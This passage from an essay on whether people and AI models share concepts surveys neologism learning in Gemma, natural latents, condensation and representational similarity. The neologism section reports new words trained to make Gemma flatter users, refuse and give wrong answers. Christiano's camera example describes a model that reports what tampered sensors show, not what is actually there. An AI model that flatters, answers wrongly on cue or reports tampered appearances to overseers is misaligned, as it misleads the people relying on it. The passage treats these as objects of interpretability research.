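Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report some evidence on the other side in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts, such as control of the centre, from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In deeper layers, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%, which they describe as a drift towards "alien representations". But low accuracy could also mean that the deeper layers hold familiar information in another form, as Othello-GPT does with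 the colours of its discs. Such measurements also can't settle the theoretical question of whether good models must come to share concepts.

Another objection is that we don't need new words because we can combine existing ones into longer descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible for any concept, but say that the descriptions would often be too cumbersome to use. Without the word "house", people would have to spell out its meaning every time, and could not easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but in making it they give up the stronger claim in their title, that existing vocabulary can't be enough.

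### Words that a model learns from examples

To show how a neologism might work in practice, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to Gemma, a small language model from Google. A language model represents each word or word piece by an embedding. The researchers trained only the new words' embeddings, using pairs of better and worse answers to prompts that contained those words. The model therefore behaves exactly as before when a prompt contains none of them.

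One new word made Gemma much more likely to follow a request for a long answer, and another made its answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma usually answers 5 or 7. Even after 100 guesses, its average chance of having found a randomly chosen number was only about 20%, whereas random guessing would reach 69% after ten. The second word raised Gemma's chance considerably.

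Both of those words taught the model a human concept. A third, "good-M", was meant to capture the model's own concept of a good answer, so the researchers trained it on the answers that Gemma had scored highest and lowest. Requests for "extremely good-M" answers produced effusive writing that scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, while requests for "extremely not good-M" answers produced an average score of 3.2 and could lead to refusals. Gemma tends to give answers a 4, so most of the difference may come from the negated request lowering the score.

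Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested seven concepts more systematically in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They also asked Gemma what each new word meant, then replaced the word in the prompt with Gemma's description or a synonym it had suggested. The scores measure how much of the difference between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples each one reproduced.

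| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The new words generally worked well, and so did most of the descriptions, which a stronger model wrote by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions. The exception is the word for using "like" often. It worked almost perfectly but its description did not work well, so a model can evidently respond to a word without being able to explain it.

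Some synonyms made no sense to people. In an informal test, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that stood for single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini, another Google model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words *machine-only synonyms*.

Other synonyms may reflect the word that training started from more than what the model learned. Each new word started as a copy of either "accurate" or "single". The word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". The word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms included "lone" and "solitary", which had almost no effect. Training the same concept from several different starting words would show which synonyms reflect what the model learned.

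### What a new word refers to

A new word's embedding is a fixed list of numbers, so it has definite effects within one model. People have to infer the word's meaning from examples, and a set of examples usually fits more than one meaning, as it did for Quine's linguist.

For example, the researchers trained one word on incorrect answers, but its description is a request for random words, broken sentences and spelling mistakes. That description scored higher than the word itself. A fluent false statement and a string of random letters both count as wrong, so the score can't show which of them the word means to Gemma.

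Hewitt and colleagues also trained three words together, one for short answers, one for answers with more numbers, and one for answers that were more probable than an ordinary answer by Gemini's estimate. The last kind has no everyday name, so it is closer to a machine concept. The table shows how often the answers were short and how often they were more probable.

| Requested with new words | Short | More probable |
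|---|---|---|
| Short | 74% | 72% |
| More probable | 63% | 67% |
| More numbers | 5% | 10% |
| More numbers and more probable | 4% | 24% |

Asking for short answers produced probable ones slightly more often than asking for probable answers did, so the word "probable" could work largely by shortening the answer. But adding the word to a request for numbers raised the share of probable answers from 10% to 24% without making more answers short, so it also seems to mean something more than "short".

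A new word thus lets people refer to a pattern before they know exactly what it is. Similarly, doctors may name a syndrome before they find its cause. The name sometimes turns out to cover two diseases, but it still helps people collect and compare cases.

People have to apply the word to new cases to narrow down what it refers to. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing whether someone understands a machine concept by asking them to predict where it applies, and gives an unnamed chess concept as an example. Suppose several grandmasters learned a word for the concept behind the bishop move, each from different prototypes, and then sorted new positions by whether the word applied. If their answers matched one another and AlphaZero's direction, the word would pick out much the same positions for the grandmasters and AlphaZero. If the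 grandmasters agreed only with one another, they would have learned a new human chess concept rather than AlphaZero's.

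## When two models of the same data must share concepts

The grandmasters' progress on AlphaZero's puzzles suggests that a person can sometimes learn a concept from a machine, but it gives no general reason to expect this. Two mathematical theories, *natural latents* and *condensation*, are meant to provide one. Both start from two models that predict the same observations with different latent variables, and give conditions under which one model's variables must be computable from the other's.

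### Rigid objects and small parts

The AI researcher Paul Christiano illustrates the problem with a person and a machine that model the same world. The person thinks in terms of rigid objects moving around, while the machine uses small parts that can gradually join or separate. The machine's model has no variable for the number of objects in a bag, so if the person asks for that number, someone has to supply a translation, such as a rule that groups the parts into objects.

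The machine can also answer indirectly, by predicting what a video of the scene would show and then working out what the person would conclude from watching it. This method gives the same answers as direct translation as long as the video is accurate. But if someone has tampered with the camera so that it shows a cat in an empty room, and the machine's model includes the tampering, direct translation gives "no cat" and the indirect method gives "cat". Examples with accurate video can't distinguish the two methods, and Christiano thinks the indirect one may well be simpler to learn.

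Christiano assumes a sensible direct translation exists, although it may lose information. For example, a machine might model bacteria while the person's model treats illness as unexplained noise. The two theories concern whether such a translation has to exist.

### Natural latents

The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, associated with John Wentworth, is the conjecture that very different minds in the same environment tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a more limited claim about two idealised reasoners, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two pieces of data, X₁ and X₂, but use different latent variables to explain the connection between them.

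A latent variable Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ carry no further information about each other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: either piece of data is enough to work out Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains for someone who knows B. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. The temperature of a gas in a closed container nearly meets both conditions. Any reasonably large region of the gas gives almost the same temperature, and someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region from those in a distant one.

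Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent variable is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Alice's can be computed from Bob's. To see why, suppose that Alice's variable is either "red" or "blue", and that it is "red" with probability p given the value of Bob's variable. By redundancy, X₁ and X₂ each reveal Alice's value. By mediation, they are independent given Bob's variable, so one would indicate "red" and the other "blue" with probability 2p(1 − p). But they always indicate the same value, so p must be 0 or 1, which means that Bob's variable determines Alice's.

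If both variables are natural, the argument works in both directions, and each is a redescription of the other.

No weaker condition would give Alice the same guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because knowing X₁ leaves nothing about it to explain. He can also use X₂. Alice's variable must therefore be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

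### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose that a coin's chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Bob's latent variable is the coin's bias, which satisfies mediation exactly. Alice's is the side that came up more often in the first batch. (Wentworth and Lorell use the median, which amounts to the same thing.)

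The second batch usually has the same majority as the first, unless the bias is close to one half. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch is left with 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable. When the conditions hold only approximately, the theorem becomes

H(Alice's variable | Bob's variable) ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error.

The bias must therefore determine the majority to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The actual value is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is fairly loose here but still useful.

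Alice's variable is a coarsening of Bob's, so the translation works in only one direction. Knowing that most flips were heads only narrows the bias to between about 0.5 and 1. The majority also doesn't satisfy mediation, because a first batch with 900 heads predicts many more heads in the second than a first batch with 600 does.

It is less clear whether the bias itself is a natural latent. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* uses the bias of a die as an example of one, since either of two batches of rolls gives a reasonable estimate of it. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) measures how much a second batch adds to the first and finds that it adds about half a bit, however long the batches are. This is because doubling the data halves the variance of the estimate, which adds ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. Longer batches can therefore make the estimate as precise as desired while hardly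 changing the redundancy error in bits.

### An object seen in patches

The figure with a round head and a square body, used earlier to test for objects in synthetic scenes, also shows how a natural latent can connect the parts of an object. Suppose the head and body always move together, but their shades vary independently. The pixels of either part are enough to determine the figure's position. Once the position is known, the head provides no more information about the body. Position is therefore an exact natural latent, and every model that fully explains the connection between the two parts must contain it. If the head and body instead move independently, they share no information, and the only natural latent is empty.

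But parts of different objects can also share a natural latent. For example, if a cup and a table appear either together or not at all, you can infer from either one that both are present. The rank test for objects would still separate them.

A natural latent can also differ from the variable a person would choose. Wentworth and Lorell use a bicycle's colour as an example of redundancy, because almost any small patch of the bicycle shows it. Suppose that the brightness of each patch is the paint's brightness multiplied by the strength of the light, and that both vary from picture to picture. Each patch shows the product but not its two factors separately. If the patches have nothing else in common, the product is the natural latent. Two models would have to share it, but neither would need a variable for the paint's brightness.

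Real patches share more than colour. A patch showing part of a wheel rim predicts where the rest of the rim will be, so colour alone doesn't satisfy mediation. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* acknowledges that everyday concepts such as cars and trees probably need several latent variables with different conditions. It also isn't obvious what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car the same thing, since each is natural over its own set of parts. That question led to a later theorem in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*.

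The theory doesn't help Quine's linguist, since "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts" are still the same variable.

It also doesn't fully solve Christiano's problem. If someone has tampered with two cameras so that both show the same cat, the natural latent over their pictures is that cat, whether or not there is a cat in the room. In the online discussion of *Natural latents*, a commenter makes the related point that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't determine.

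### Condensation

All the parts of a bicycle share its colour, but only the two wheels share a wheel size. A theory of concepts should account for both kinds of shared property. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) does this by allowing many latent variables, each relevant to a different set of questions.

Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains the idea with the example of an information desk. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor can ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimise the text the clerk has to fetch, no matter how much is stored. Ordinary data compression minimises the total length, so it may mix everything together in one short but unreadable file.

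*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A coin flip decides whether three words will be about animals or tools. Each word is then chosen at random from two options, "cat" and "dog" for animals or "hammer" and "saw" for tools. The topic is one bit, and each word choice is one more. The table shows how many bits the clerk has to fetch under four filing systems.

| Filing system | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
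|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate notebook for each word | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| One notebook for everything | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Topic in a notebook tagged with all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic in a notebook tagged only with words 2 and 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Lowest possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Separate notebooks repeat the topic, and a single notebook includes words that are irrelevant to some questions. Only the system that files the topic under all three words reaches the minimum for every question. The fourth system has the right concept but the wrong tags, so word 1 needs its own copy of the topic.

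More generally, let Y_S be the notebook whose tags are the set S. The cost of a set of questions A is

cost(A) = Σ H(Y_S | all notebooks with broader tags) ≥ H(X_A),

where the sum covers every notebook with at least one tag in A, and X_A stands for the answers. A notebook can rely on the notebooks with broader tags because the clerk always fetches those too. A filing system is a *perfect condensation* if its cost equals H(X_A) for every A.

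According to Eisenstat's *objectivity theorem*, two perfect condensations of the same answers must correspond. For any set of tags, the notebook with those tags and all the notebooks with broader sets together contain the same information in both systems. In the example, two people who file the words perfectly must both have a notebook for the topic, though one may write "animals" where the other writes "0".

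When the filing is only nearly perfect, information can leak into notebooks with similar tags, so the match is looser. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) explains that notebooks should still match one to one if their tags are different enough. Otherwise, a few notebooks in one system determine each notebook in the other. For example, suppose a walker takes random steps to the left and right, and two people summarise the walk by recording the walker's position at a few times. If they choose different times, no entry on one list has an exact counterpart on the other, but a few entries on one list are enough to estimate any entry on the other fairly well.

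### How the two theories are related

A natural latent gives a simple condensation. The latent goes into a notebook tagged with every observation, and whatever is left of each observation goes into its own notebook. To go from a condensation to a latent, one can combine all the notebooks that have more than one tag. The result satisfies mediation, but recovering it may take all but one of the observations. A single observation is enough only if no smaller group shares something extra, as the two wheels do.

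Condensation describes wholes and parts more naturally than the theory of natural latents does, because concepts that apply to a whole object have more tags than those that apply to a part. It also has notebooks for random details that belong to a single observation. Demski believes the theory of natural latents leaves these details out.

However, Eisenstat doubts that scenes made up of the colours at many points meet the strict conditions for a one-to-one match. Suppose that one latent variable gives the rough shape of a tree and another gives the shape of a branch. The two variables are easy to separate when the branch is small, because one can recover the shape of the tree without looking at the branch, but not when the branch is a large part of the tree. Objects with parts of every size are common, so this limitation affects many of the cases that researchers care about most.

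### What noise does to shared variables

Exact natural latents are fragile. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) considers a case where Alice and Bob each see one fair bit. Bob's bit is normally a copy of Alice's, but sometimes it is an independent coin flip instead.

| Chance of replacement | Largest variable that both can work out with certainty | Information that the bits share |
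|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1.000 bits |
| 1% | 0 bits | 0.955 bits |
| 10% | 0 bits | 0.714 bits |

With even 1% noise, every combination of the two bits is possible, so Alice can never be certain of Bob's. No exact shared variable remains, although the two bits still almost always agree.

Useful natural latents are therefore nearly always approximate. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* shows that the errors are connected by an equation that holds for any data:

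r₁ + r₂ = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + m

Here m is the mediation error, and r₁ and r₂ are the amounts of information about Λ that an observer can't recover from X₁ alone or X₂ alone. I(A; B) is the information that A and B share. If one bit is a copy of another with a 10% chance of being flipped, the two bits share 0.531 bits of information. The simplest variable that fully explains the connection between them carries 0.873 bits. When m is zero, r₁ + r₂ is 0.342, so each observer is missing about 0.17 bits of the concept.

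For normally distributed data, the post derives the best possible trade-off between mediation error and the information each observer lacks. If two views are very similar but not identical, each observer will be missing nearly half a bit of a concept that explains all of their agreement. Accepting a small mediation error reduces that loss considerably. The post concludes that people and AI systems will never hold exactly the same concept unless their views coincide. This seems right, but missing half a bit of a twenty-bit variable would rarely matter.

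### The tiny mixtures counterexample

The errors discussed so far are in the latent variables. Alice and Bob must still make identical predictions, which two trained networks never do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that similar predictions may not be enough to guarantee shared concepts.

Alice and Bob each model a channel that receives a million random bits and outputs another million. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. Alice's natural latent is the whole message, and Bob's is empty. Both meet the conditions for a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit. Alice's latent contains a million more bits than Bob's, yet the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the difference between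 their predictions, is only about 50 bits.

Several readers replied that this may be the correct result. Fifty bits of evidence would persuade someone who gave a theory a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true, and a short description of one decisive experiment can change how scientists think about a whole field. Another reader argued that sensible people would keep the two theories of the channel separate rather than look for one set of concepts to cover both.

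These are good reasons not to expect Alice and Bob to share concepts in this case. The problem remains for networks, though, because 50 bits is a small difference over a long text. Two language models whose predictions differ by 0.05 bits per token would differ by 50 bits after 1,000 tokens. The theorem then guarantees nothing about their latent variables, although these may still be similar.

The post also proposes a repair, which is to construct a latent variable by redrawing each piece of data at random, given all the others. For the channel, Alice's and Bob's versions of this variable still contain very different amounts of information, but what each value implies about the data differs by only about 100 bits on average. A proof added to the post later gives a general bound of this kind, which weakens as the number of pieces grows. In the 2025 discussion of *Natural latents*, someone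 replying still conceded that the main theorem isn't robust when predictions agree only approximately.

The problem also arises outside artificial channels. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have dissimilar representations even when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is small. They also found dissimilar representations in image classifiers that performed about equally well.

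### Who chooses the observations

Both theories start with data that someone has already divided into pieces. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on X₁ and X₂. Demski prefers to think of the pieces in condensation as questions of interest, partly because dividing up observations already imposes a conceptual frame on them.

In the table of coloured shapes, the notebooks depend on which questions we start with. If the questions are "what colour?" and "what shape?", the perfect condensation has one notebook for colour and one for shape. Replacing the second question with "what remainder?" replaces the shape notebook with one for the remainder, even though the items are the same. The theorem guarantees agreement between two people who start with the same questions, but it can't show that colour and shape are the right things to ask about.

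If someone asks about all three, no perfect condensation exists. Each variable has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and any two determine the third, so all three together have only 3.17 bits. The answers for colour and shape already use all 3.17 bits, so the notebook tagged only "remainder" must be empty. By the same reasoning, so must the notebooks tagged only "colour" and only "shape". A question about colour alone should use 1.58 bits, so the other 1.58 must be in the notebook tagged "shape and remainder", the only one left without a colour tag. The same holds for the other two pairs, so the three notebooks would need 1.58 bits each, or 4.75 in total, which is more than the 3.17 available.

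This problem arises in practice in Kirchner's experiments. He turned features from language models into yes-or-no concepts and tagged each with the text positions it was related to. On the openings of children's stories, the entries of a sparse autoencoder gave a better condensation score than principal component analysis, which did better than random directions. On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than filing each token separately. Kirchner attributes this to using token positions as the observations. "Once upon a time" always occurs at the start of a story, whereas the fifth word of a random passage has no particular role.

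The autoencoder did worse than PCA on a task where the shared concept was which of 50 words came first. When only four concepts were allowed, each of the autoencoder's entries picked out a single word, while each of PCA's covered about a fifth of the cases. Identifying one word out of 50 takes 5.64 bits. Four single-word entries provide about 0.56 bits, and four broad ones can provide up to about 2.9.

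These scores compare methods but don't test the objectivity theorem. As Kirchner acknowledges, a test would have to show that two representations with good scores contain the same concepts under the same tags. Dictionaries trained from different random starts would be a natural test case, since many of their entries don't match.

### From an ideal reasoner to a trained network

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* suggests how the theorem could apply to a network, which has only activations and not an explicit probability model like Alice's or Bob's. Suppose Alice explains a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, and a network has learned to make the same predictions in some unknown way. If a researcher finds activations that mediate between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred, those activations must encode roughly what Alice calls the bias.

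The theorem shows that the activations encode Alice's variable only in the weak sense that some function computes it from them, and it puts no limit on how complicated that function is. The converse proof even allowed Bob to use the raw data X₁ as his latent variable. A network that stored the pixels of half a picture would satisfy mediation between the two halves, and its activations would determine every natural latent over them, but this would not show that it had the concepts of a rabbit or a bicycle. Sutter and colleagues found the same weakness in interventions that allow any reversible function. For a network to share a concept in a useful sense, the variable should also be fairly easy to read from the activations, and later layers should depend on it.

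Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect more than this from trained systems. Both are plausible but informal, and neither is part of the theorem. First, a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system with limited capacity would benefit from using it to predict one part of the world from another. Second, it is the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so it would suit a system that has to work when any one input is missing.

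*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) tries to connect the two kinds of model more directly. It assumes that hidden concepts c generate a text and its next token, and that the data are diverse enough. A language model's representation of a text x is then approximately

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c = cᵢ | x)] + b,

where the bracket lists the log probability of every possible combination of concepts. This explains why linear probes could succeed, since each activation is a weighted sum of those log probabilities. But A is an unknown table of weights that can mix them, so the result doesn't identify a separate direction for each concept without further assumptions.

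### Evidence that networks converge

The best-known evidence for shared concepts comes from measurements of similarity between networks. In 2024, Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models using pictures and their captions. They found each item's nearest neighbours in both networks and measured how much the two sets overlapped. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, and Huh and colleagues based the Platonic Representation Hypothesis partly on this result. The highest scores were about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical neighbours, and they left open whether this was strong or weak agreement.

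Later measurements have given mixed support. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, learned to translate between the embeddings of different text models without any pairs of matching embeddings. This would hardly be possible if the embeddings were arranged in unrelated ways. But Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that wider and deeper networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items were neighbours remained.

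Two networks can share nearest neighbours even if they agree only on very broad categories. Suppose that both sort 1,000 pictures into the same 16 categories of equal size but arrange the pictures within each category independently. Each picture then has about 61 others in its category, and its ten nearest neighbours in each network are a random selection from those. The two lists of neighbours would overlap by about 10/61, or 0.16, on average. A score of that size could therefore reflect shared categories such as "animal" and "building" without any agreement about individual objects or their parts.

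Two networks can place the same inputs at exactly the same distances from each other and still represent them with different concepts. Suppose one network represents the figure with a head and a body by two numbers, the position of the head (h) and the position of the body (b). Another network with the same distances uses (h + b)/√2, which measures where the figure is, and (b − h)/√2, which measures how far apart its parts are.

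| Picture | First network (h, b) | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (1.41, −1.41) |
| 3 | (2, 2) | (2.83, 0) |

In both networks, pictures 1 and 2 are 2 units apart, as are pictures 2 and 3, while pictures 1 and 3 are 2.83 apart. The distances between any other pictures also match, because the second network's numbers are a rotation of the first's. Every measure based on distances would therefore give the two networks a perfect similarity score, even though one has a variable for each part and the other has one variable for the whole and one for its arrangement.

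A researcher could distinguish the two networks by increasing the first number in each, which should move only the head in the first network and the whole figure in the second. The result would still depend on the researcher's decision to change one number at a time, which matters only if later layers treat those numbers separately.
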